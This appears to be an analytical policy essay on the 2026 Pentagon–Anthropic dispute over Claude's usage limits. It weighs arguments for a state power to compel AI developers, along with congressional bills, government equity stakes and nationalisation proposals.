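An ally could instead ask for a copy of the weights on its own servers. The developer could not easily switch that copy off, but Washington could block the transfer, or block later versions so that the ally's model fell behind. A government that downloads openly published weights avoids the risk of a blocked transfer. But many of those models are Chinese, and Duffy reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Beijing could not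 withdraw a downloaded copy, but a defence ministry would still have to check it for hidden behaviour.

Duffy argues that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weakens the competitive position of American technology companies by damaging trust in their independence. The February dispute supports this only indirectly, since it concerned the US government's own use of Claude. The June order gives allies a more direct reason to worry, because US officials decided who abroad could use a commercial model.

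## Whether one company's refusal shows that the state needs power to compel

Officials in China, France and Britain have legal powers to take more from an AI developer than a US president probably can. Anthropic's refusal raises the question of whether the United States needs a similar power. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Military decisions belong to elected authority.
2. A supplier that limits how the military uses its model controls some of those decisions.
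3. The state cannot simply buy an equivalent model elsewhere.
4. Existing law gives the state no adequate remedy when a supplier refuses.

The conclusion is that the state needs a standing power to compel access, one that is already law before anyone refuses. The argument depends on all four premises. For instance, if the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, it doesn't need to compel anyone, even if the refusal was wrong.

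This argument combines points made by Pentagon officials, technology writers and executives, and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the Trump administration. Nobody in the dispute made the argument in quite this form, and some of these sources stopped short of its conclusion. AFPI, for example, defended the exclusion of Anthropic and accepted that a company may turn down government business.

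### The case for compulsion

The Pentagon's argument starts from its dependence on one company. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence contractor whose software includes Claude, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said on a podcast in March that he had imagined the software failing, or refusing a request, in the next such raid and leaving troops at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). By his account, he told Hegseth, and the leadership realised that it relied on one provider "without another alternative". Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model approved for classified settings.

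AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk to operations even if it does not want to sabotage them. Thayer, a senior fellow there, added that a company cannot expect to benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

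Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, made the democratic argument. He pointed out that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" have no settled meaning. A navy that stations an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast may call this defence, while the country there may call it aggression. Luckey argued that whoever interprets such words in a contract is making military policy, and that voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president.

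Ben Thompson quoted Luckey with approval in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, but his own argument was harsher. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. He reasoned that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, its developers will hold power that rivals the state's, which no state will tolerate. Anthropic would then have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

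Together these arguments make a serious case for a power to compel. A government might discover during a war that its best tool belongs to a company that objects to the intended use, and that a replacement will take months. Congress might not be able to pass a law in time. It would be safer for the government to have the power beforehand and rarely use it.

### Which elected authority decides

Hardly anyone disputes that elected authorities should make military decisions. Amodei himself wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes them.

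But Congress is also elected, and the Constitution gives it the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Thompson wanted Anthropic to leave decisions to "Congress and the President". Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, replied that Congress was missing from the affair. Rozenshtein thinks the government would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Congress had set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, because Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military.

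Duffy argues that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should decide how a country may use AI in war or to watch its own citizens. She notes that as of February 27, lawmakers had contributed little more than a letter. In it, four senators from both parties who lead on defence policy and spending asked Anthropic and the Pentagon to keep negotiating. Hegseth publicly broke off talks that day, so officials disagreed about whether to continue them.

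The premise is therefore true, and it rules out a company commanding troops. But it does not show that a Secretary alone may decide which private technology must serve them, because forcing citizens to supply the military is itself a decision for legislators. A company that declines to sell is also not making a military decision. If a factory refuses to make landmines, the army is still free to use them if someone else makes them.

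### A limit agreed in advance or a veto in real time

Suppose an army hires a lorry under a contract that forbids carrying explosives. The rule limits what the army has bought, but its planners know this from the start and can hire a different lorry for the ammunition. If the contract instead requires the driver to phone the owner for permission each time, the owner becomes a participant in the operation, and the army may learn the answer only when the convoy is ready to leave.

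Hegseth objected to both. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he told Amodei at the February 24 meeting that he would not let a company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

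Much of the evidence for a real-time veto concerns a conversation about missile defence, and accounts of it differ. Albergotti (2026) published the first in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The Washington Post published another a few days later, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael gave a third under oath in the California case.

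| Source of the account | Date of the conversation | Scenario | What Anthropic reportedly said |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles approaching the United States | Officials should check with the company during the attack |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | A nuclear strike by an intercontinental missile | They could call, and "we'd work it out" |
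| Michael's declaration of March 24 | December 4, 2025 | None mentioned | The Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the two limits |

Anthropic called the first two accounts "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered a specific exemption.

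The differences in date and weapon could mean there were two conversations, or that officials retold one inconsistently. Michael's declaration carries the most weight because he swore to it, but he was a party to the negotiations and did not mention missiles. Anthropic denied that officials would have needed permission to intercept a missile, but that does not rule out a discussion of exceptions for other uses. Both sides may be partly right, because the company could have offered both to consider unusual cases by phone and to exempt missile defence in writing.

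The draft contracts are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting. If Anthropic's description of its drafts is accurate, the attack that alarmed Michael would not have required a call.

The Pentagon still has a reasonable objection to a list of exemptions, because commanders cannot foresee every use they will need. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. In the podcast, Michael gave the example of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The Republic reports that he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, when a human operator might not be able to distinguish the target unaided. An exemption for missile defence would cover that case, but not other uses that nobody had foreseen.

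Even a fixed limit needs interpreting, as Luckey noted, but on a classified network a military officer would have interpreted it, and Anthropic could only have complained afterwards. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He added that such a use would not have crossed either of the company's limits, but a company with a veto over operations would have known whether it had occurred.

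A refusal trained into the model comes closer to a veto, because the model may decline a request during an operation and the officer using it cannot override the refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two disputed uses through safeguards built into Claude as well as through its contract. Trained refusals were also the D.C. Circuit majority's main concern. If a company uses training to enforce its own reading of a disputed contract, commanders will find that harder to plan around than an open prohibition.

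Refusals trained into a model are the best support for the claim that a supplier can control military decisions. But a power to cancel usage policies would not remove these refusals, and other developers' models also refuse some requests. Axios reports that Amodei told Hegseth the two limits had never stopped the Pentagon's work or caused a problem for anyone in the field.

### Rival suppliers and the removal of Claude

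At the start of 2026, the Pentagon could not easily have replaced Claude on classified networks, largely because of how the government had bought technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer traces Anthropic's lead to 2013, when intelligence agencies formed a partnership with Amazon that led to Amazon's cloud handling classified material. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 the two companies joined Palantir to offer Claude to military and spy agencies. Michael acknowledged another reason, which was that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department while its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers.

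Competitors soon caught up, at least on paper, when xAI, OpenAI and reportedly Google agreed to classified work. Michael said in the podcast, "I want all of them," because "I need redundancy". Redundancy is a sensible answer to the dependence he described, and he could get it by buying more models.

Even after signing a contract for a replacement, the Pentagon has to approve and test the new model, contractors have to adapt their software, and staff have to learn where the model makes mistakes. Duffy quotes a defence official who told Axios before the deadline that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". Ma reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify possible targets quickly.

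The Pentagon seems to have replaced Anthropic's tools in about the six months it had allowed. In September the department stated that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. BBC News reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. If these accounts are right, it replaced a deeply embedded model during a war. Little is known about how well the replacements perform, what the change cost, or whether it harmed any operations. It is also unclear whether the statement covered the National Security Agency's use of Mythos.

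Mythos is the best evidence that substitutes are sometimes inadequate, since officials wanted it while they were removing Claude. The government may have several suppliers of general-purpose models but only one that can do a particular task, and in cybersecurity a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. However, Anthropic gave agencies access to Mythos without being ordered to. By late June the government was asking OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that Anthropic's lead had narrowed in less than three months.

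The state therefore could not buy elsewhere for a short time in early 2026, and may have been unable to again that spring for one capability. It could be in that position for longer if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, or if every developer refused the same use. Engineers could bring about an industry-wide refusal if enough of them agreed. On March 7 Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

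An industry-wide refusal would be a much stronger reason for compulsion than Anthropic's refusal was, because the Pentagon would have no other supplier. But it might also indicate that the technology was not ready. Officials would have to consider whether several competitors with strong commercial reasons to say yes had all been wrong to refuse.

### Whether the government could just stop using it

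Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, was the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution. Shortly before the designation, he told The Washington Post that if the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's terms, "the solution to that problem is to cancel the contract". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the D.C. Circuit, saying the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs. Even Thompson acknowledged that one could see the dispute as ending properly, with the Pentagon removing Claude and finding an alternative.

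Ball objected to everything beyond cancellation. He published an essay called "Clawed" on March 2, and Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes him as describing a "death rattle of the old republic". He had helped to write the administration's own AI policy, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. But an objection to destroying a company for refusing is not in itself an objection to a limited power to order supplies from it, for payment and under a court's supervision.

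Cancelling a contract also works badly if the need is urgent. The talks with Anthropic broke down hours before American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran. If Claude stops working tomorrow, a commander whose systems rely on it cannot wait six months for a replacement.

Anthropic's refusal would not have shut off its models on classified networks, because they keep running without the company's help. The Pentagon needed continued supply during the war, and a priority order under the Defense Production Act could probably have secured that for a model Anthropic was still selling. The law leaves a smaller gap for a use that the supplier has always excluded, that no other supplier will provide, and that the military needs before anyone can build a substitute. The dispute did not produce a documented case of this kind.

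The government's other concern is that ending its own contract leaves the model inside products from companies such as Palantir. This is a real difficulty because the Pentagon may not know which models its contractors use or what they have promised the developers. It also learns about problems second-hand. According to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery, a Palantir executive told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid, which the executive had taken as disapproval.

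The Pentagon could address this through its contracts with the companies whose products use AI models. It could require them to disclose which models they use, keep a tested alternative ready and report any supplier's objection in writing. None of this requires power over an unwilling developer. If the worry is that an untrustworthy model will remain in another company's product, the remedy is to exclude the model, since forcing its developer to supply more of it would make the problem worse.

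### Refusal as a check on the state

Opponents of compulsion argue that a company's freedom to refuse protects citizens when the law has not kept up with technology. Amodei gave the example of using AI to profile Americans from purchased data.

The concern may have been less hypothetical than officials suggested. On February 26 the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance. The next day, according to an Axios report cited by R Street, Michael offered Anthropic a deal by phone that would have let the government collect and analyse Americans' location data, browsing history and financial information. The report relied on one source familiar with the talks. Officials may not have regarded such analysis as mass surveillance, but disagreement over what that term covers is a good reason to want the limit in a contract.

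Duffy adds that OpenAI can enforce the limits in its own agreement only by walking away. A standing power to compel could take that option away from every developer. Any limit a company negotiated, even one the government had freely accepted, would then last only until the government decided to override it.

Thompson shares the worry about surveillance. He calls AI a "friction solvent", because many protections people thought the law gave them came mostly from the effort that surveillance used to take. But he thinks this calls for new legislation and stronger oversight, and that asking an unelected executive to decide leads towards despotism. A company can refuse for selfish or foolish reasons as easily as for good ones, and the public has no vote on who runs it.

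The podcaster Robert Wiblin replies that people may judge the outcome as well as the process. He argues that it is not hypocritical to believe that elected officials should generally decide and also to weigh the real harm this would cause in a particular case. This is a good defence of Amodei's choice as a matter of conscience, but it is less help to a legislator, who has to write one rule for Amodei and for executives with worse judgment.

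A company needs less of a democratic mandate to decline work than an official needs to command it, because the government can still act by other means after a refusal. That difference shrinks as the company becomes harder to replace. A sole supplier's refusal has nearly the same effect as a prohibition, so the complaint that nobody elected its executives is much stronger.

A company's refusal is also a weak check on the state in a competitive market. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting other models for any lawful use. It drew public attention to purchased data, and within days OpenAI had added a clause about it to its own agreement. So a refusal by one of several suppliers mainly gains time and publicity, which help citizens only if legislators or courts respond.

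### What one dispute can show

This single case is enough to show that the Pentagon can come to depend on one AI supplier, and that the supplier may then refuse its terms. When the possible harm is grave, one warning may justify action, just as an airline would repair a fault that nearly caused a crash. But the action has to address the problem, which Michael described as dependence on one supplier. More suppliers and better testing would reduce that dependence whether or not the government had a power to compel.

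The dispute provides little evidence about whether existing remedies are adequate, because the Pentagon did not try the obvious ones. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, observes that the department used a rare supply chain power instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Hegseth also did not issue an order under the Defense Production Act, so it is unknown how much one would have achieved.

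The case was also unusual because Anthropic and the administration were already at odds. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of "fear-mongering" months earlier, and it had opposed the administration on chip exports and state AI laws. Steven Feldstein, who studies AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". The dispute over the two clauses might have ended in a compromise if officials had liked the supplier better. Michael himself thought a compromise with Anthropic was very close on March 4.

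Thompson's argument depends least on these details, so the refusal is not evidence for it. He accepts that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful" that they rival the military, but he is concerned about where the technology is heading. If he is right, the state has reason to want control over an obedient developer too, since its executives could change their minds. His argument would be supported by evidence that AI capability is concentrating in one or two companies faster than the government can find alternatives. His prediction that Anthropic must submit or face destruction had not come true by December. The company had kept its limits, its valuation had risen, and the Pentagon had moved to other suppliers.

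The evidence that the state needs power to compel would be stronger if an operation had failed because of a limit set by a supplier, or if the Pentagon had tried and failed to meet an urgent need elsewhere. Officials have described such events as possible but have not publicly identified one that happened.

### Three thought experiments

Since the real dispute leaves the hardest questions open, it helps to change its facts.

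**A sole supplier during an invasion.** Suppose an enemy lands troops in Alaska and jams radio signals, so the defenders' drones can work only if they choose targets themselves. Only one developer has a model that can do this, but its contract terms forbid use in autonomous weapons and it will not make an exception. All four premises are true in this case, and the case for compulsion is very strong because people may die if the developer holds to its terms.

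Whether an order would help the army depends on why the developer refuses. If it objects on principle, the army would get a working defence, but if it objects because the model mistakes civilians for soldiers one time in ten, the order wouldn't make the model more reliable. Officials could decide to accept that risk, but they would need an honest account of it from engineers they had just overruled. The example also supports only a power that lasts as long as the emergency, so it doesn't justify letting the Pentagon compel a supplier during a peacetime negotiation.

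Suppose the owner of the leading AI developer opposes foreign wars. A president from the other party lawfully decides to arm an ally, and the owner forbids the Pentagon to use the model to plan the deliveries. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would see this as a rich man trying to overrule an election. But if the same president could compel developers, and ordered one to search purchased location data for everyone who had visited a gun show, many people who supported Hegseth would want that developer to be able to refuse.

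A fair rule has to give acceptable results in both cases, whoever is president. Letting the supplier decline does so as long as the government can buy from someone else. A power to compel could also be fair if it depended on a need that officials had to prove rather than on their opinion of the company's motives. The announcements of February 27, which attacked a "woke" company and its ideology, show how easily an official could use such a power against a political opponent.

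Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that it can lawfully buy phone records and use an AI model to list everyone who attended a protest outside a military base. No statute forbids this, no court has ruled on it, and four in five Americans oppose it in polls. The government could have the list within days if it can compel the developer, but if the developer can refuse, officials must persuade a competitor or do the work slowly, which gives opponents time to go to court or to Congress.

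Public opinion cannot be the only test, however. Most citizens might also reject an order to protect an unpopular minority or to honour a treaty with an ally they dislike, and a developer that refused to help with those would not be defending democracy. How the order came to be lawful matters more. A company can no longer argue that the law has yet to address a use once Congress has debated and approved it. But if the use is lawful only because Congress has never considered it, a power to compel would let officials force companies to help anyway.

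## Legislation, public ownership and other forms the authority could take

Congress could itself decide which of the disputed uses of AI to allow, instead of leaving the decision to a Secretary or a supplier. It could also change what officials may demand of a developer, send evaluators into AI companies, or make the government a part-owner of those companies. Most of these proposals would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because they concern the safety of new models or the profits from them.

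### Rules for military AI

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because he thinks the values in military AI matter too much to be left to a Cold War production statute. Such rules would limit what the Pentagon may do with models it buys from any supplier, but would not give it new access to any model.

If Congress had required a person to approve every lethal strike and barred agencies from profiling Americans with purchased data, "any lawful use" would have excluded roughly what Anthropic's two limits excluded, and the company could probably have signed the clause. If Congress had expressly permitted both uses, Anthropic could still have objected that Claude was too unreliable to choose targets, and a law permitting those uses would not have forced the company to sell.

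A statute protects citizens better than a contract does against a president they distrust, because it binds every agency and still applies when the government changes suppliers. But the president's lawyers interpret the statute first, often in secret, and few outsiders would learn of a breach on a classified network. Congress would therefore need to give someone independent, such as an inspector general, access to records of how officials used the models.

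### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress usually sets Pentagon policy in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, before the Senate had managed to begin debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By early December, leaders of both chambers were finishing a joint text, and people familiar with the talks expected its release within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The provisions below come from the summer versions, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

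The House bill would create a programme to record and fix problems with the Pentagon's AI systems, from development and purchase to operation. It would also set up a framework, described in MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, for approving and installing new models faster. Neither measure would give the Pentagon a model that a developer declined to sell.

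Both would help with weaknesses that the dispute exposed. Faster approval would have made Claude easier to replace. A record of incidents might have shown the courts how often Claude refused requests on military systems. The government instead relied heavily on refusals at a civilian health agency. Officials could misuse such a record by logging only the failures of a supplier they dislike, so suppliers should be able to see and respond to the entries about them.

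A provision on intellectual property could affect access more. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers' versions of the bill would make "government purpose rights" the default. Under existing defence rules, these rights let the government use and modify software for its own purposes and share it with contractors working for it. The Senate version covers only noncommercial products and services, while the House version covers all software and technical data under a "contract, subcontract, or other agreement", unless someone proves otherwise.

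If a court counted model weights as software, the House version might let the Pentagon use a delivered copy of Claude without following the usage policy, and try to retrain it. That would reverse the present rule, under which the Pentagon has to bargain for such rights. A developer would probably try to avoid the new default by proving that it paid for the model's development itself, since the existing rules for noncommercial software depend largely on who paid.

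The House version would have strengthened the Pentagon's position in a dispute like Anthropic's, but only for models that a developer had already delivered. A developer could respond by hosting its models itself instead of delivering them, or by leaving the defence market. For readers who distrust the Pentagon, this provision is more worrying than the new programmes, because it could remove a supplier's limits without any official having to demand it.

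### Changes to the exclusion and production laws

Congress could also change the statutes that officials used or threatened to use against Anthropic. It could define "manipulate" in Section 4713 to mean only covert or deceptive acts, which is Judge Henderson's reading. A supplier would then no longer be a supply chain risk just for openly insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon would then need another way to keep an unwanted model out of its contractors' products. Congress could let it exclude a named product from particular contracts without finding that the supplier is a security threat. These two changes would have settled much of the litigation, because the Pentagon could have removed Claude and Anthropic would have kept its reputation. An official could still use the milder power to punish a critic, so the supplier would need notice and a right to reply.

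The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would restrict when a president may issue priority orders, but the main uncertainty in Anthropic's case was what an order may require. Congress could settle that by stating whether the Act covers usage policies, retraining and weights.

A narrow power might let a president order a company to supply an existing model without its usage policy for 90 days, after proving to a judge that the need is urgent and no other supplier can meet it. Hegseth would probably have failed that test in February, since other developers were accepting his terms. A broader power, with no test of need, would have given him what he wanted, but it would also have let any later president override a limit the government had agreed to.

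### The frontier AI bills

Three proposals before Congress in early December concern the dangers of new models more generally. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The terms of access differ widely between two other plans: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, and a draft that Anthropic has offered to lawmakers.

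| Proposal | Who examines a model | What the government could do | Limits on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a Commerce licence | Suspend or restrict development if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Internal review and some court review of emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Withhold the approval a developer needs to release a model | Officials do not do the testing themselves |
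| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most powers begin only after 18 months |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Demand code, training data and weights, and bar deployment if a developer refuses | Only Congress can approve a change in which models it covers |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | Ask a federal judge to halt a model | A judge decides, and only Commerce may ask |

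Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four other sponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That version would require only very large developers to hire licensed organisations for continuing assessments, so the government would learn an assessor's conclusions without necessarily handling the model. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* puts the size thresholds at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

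The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose placing evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The sponsors also promised due process, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

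The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes furthest because it would require developers to give the Energy Department their weights on request. It would cover models above the computing threshold in President Biden's reporting order, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so a copy supplied for testing would be close to officials who could put it to military use. Congress could reduce that risk by making it a crime to use the copy for anything but evaluation.

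None of these plans would have settled the 2026 dispute, because Anthropic was not objecting to inspection and already had a testing agreement with the government. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Amodei went further on November 30, proposing that evaluators with "employee-like access" work inside AI companies. A developer can accept almost complete inspection and still refuse to let the government use its model for surveillance.

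One safety bill might have made the Pentagon's fear that a developer could disable its AI more realistic. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to keep a means to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. President Trump's June memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable the AI their staff depend on. Unless Congress exempted military deployments or gave the Pentagon control of the switch, a developer might be unable to satisfy both requirements.

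A power to approve or block models could also become a bargaining tool. Suppose the MONITOR Act were law and a developer refused the Pentagon's terms while its next model was awaiting approval. An official who wanted to help the Pentagon could ask for more tests, and each week of delay might cost the developer more than the defence contract was worth. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A formal process could improve on informal pressure if the law set deadlines and required officials to give reasons that a court could review.

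Using independent assessors would move some of this power out of the government, but Commerce would still decide who gets a licence. Amuse on X warns that a shortage of assessors could work like a ban. It notes that the July version of FRONTIER would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, study the market every year. Evaluators inside a company pose a different risk because they would see its unreleased models and methods. Congress could forbid them from passing on anything for operational use, but a distrustful reader would also want someone outside the executive branch to check.

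Anthropic's draft bill would give a judge a role when the government tries to block a company's model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model's development or deployment.

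This would have protected Anthropic more in June, when Commerce's directive led it to switch off two models, than in March, because the Pentagon would still have been free to remove Claude from its own systems. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in such limits, but requiring a judge's approval first is a good safeguard whoever proposes it, provided the judge can act quickly enough in a real emergency.

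Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need Republican votes to override a veto, and Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican sponsor.

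### Government shares and vetoes

A government can also gain influence by owning part of a developer. An ordinary minority stake carries votes, if any, in proportion to its size, while a golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the holding.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recounts how the Trump administration turned grants already promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent, and obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as part of Nippon Steel's purchase of the company. The government had leverage because Intel wanted the money and the steel deal needed its permission. Control over the approval of new AI models could give officials the same kind of leverage.

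In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, to ease political pressure. Trump presented government stakes as a way to share AI's profits with the public, but Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes them as a cut that companies pay so that he will not attack them. OpenAI's reported motive gives that criticism some support, though it does not show that anyone threatened the company.

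A 10 per cent stake would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the other shareholders could have outvoted the government. A golden share, which carries a veto, might have settled it if the veto covered the company's terms for military customers. But Anthropic would first have had to agree to the veto, which would have amounted to giving up its two limits.

A president could also use the veto for purposes unrelated to defence, such as stopping a developer from publishing unwelcome research or from selling to a country he was quarrelling with. Even a stake without a veto would give the government a financial reason to favour a company it partly owned over competitors when awarding contracts or judging the safety of a model.

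Bernie Sanders' plan to take half the stock of large AI companies would give the government much more control. The companies would pay the stock as a one-time tax into a public fund, which would have voting shares, board seats and the power to "block decisions" that harm citizens. The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026) traces the idea to the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed collecting a tax in shares but left the rate to politicians. They wanted a rate high enough to give the public a say in corporate decisions but low enough not to discourage much private investment.

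Exactly half the votes would let the government block the other shareholders but not outvote them. To make Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", it would have needed support from at least one other shareholder or from the directors. The result would also depend on who controlled the fund. Trustees could block the surveillance of Americans, as supporters of Sanders' plan might hope, but trustees who answered to Trump could have voted for Hegseth's terms in February 2026. Appointing trustees for fixed terms, with no power for a president to dismiss them, would reduce that danger but also make the fund less useful to a government that wanted access.

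### Full nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the companies completely. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that its owners cannot be trusted with it. He adds that outsiders cannot see inside the companies, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could cause human extinction or merely deceiving investors.

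Three days later, Ackerman (2026) called this "a sovereignty question" in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He wrote that the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act for the confiscation. His plan would need a new statute, because the Act no longer covers requisitions, and a great deal of money, because a taking requires compensation.

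Ackerman's point about secrecy is better than his legal plan, because the public depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. But evaluators inside the companies could address that dependence without a change of owner. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the national security state. Nationalisation could complete that process, since the models would belong to the same government that runs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

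In March, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned other technology leaders that they would bring about nationalisation if they took away office jobs and refused to help the military, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. He was making a political prediction and gave no reason to think nationalisation would be right.

By September, Karp was arguing that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to talk about government involvement to shift their legal liabilities, for instance over copyright. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), he expected many of Palantir's customers to sue the AI companies unless the state took them over. Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the word "nationalisation" when calling for more oversight, according to the same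 article.

Karp's argument also holds only if a change of ownership would make the claims disappear. If the government bought a company's shares, the company would still owe whatever it owed before. To remove the claims, Congress would have to grant the company immunity, at copyright owners' expense, or agree to pay its debts with taxpayers' money. His warning is a good reason to read the terms of any takeover closely, but it is weak evidence that the companies want one.

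In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies deserve support and which technical ideas to pursue, and that competition makes those choices better. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

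The 2026 dispute supports his point about competition, since the Pentagon could replace Claude only because other developers had built suitable models. His argument would be weaker if one developer pulled far ahead, because there would be little competition left to protect. It is also less persuasive against a small non-voting stake, which would give officials few decisions to make.

Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, also opposed government ownership. Asked on September 16 whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he replied, "I hope not," according to BOL News. He did not want the government "to get in the middle," but he also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. His position was consistent with the negotiations, in which he had sought freedom to use Anthropic's model without responsibility for running the company.

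In 2024, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested an arrangement between a contract and a takeover. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes it as a voluntary consortium that the leading developers and cloud companies would join, under government direction, as AI approached superintelligence. The government would get access by agreement, but a company that refused to join would face a state allied with all its competitors. The Pentagon would also have fewer independent suppliers once the other companies had combined.

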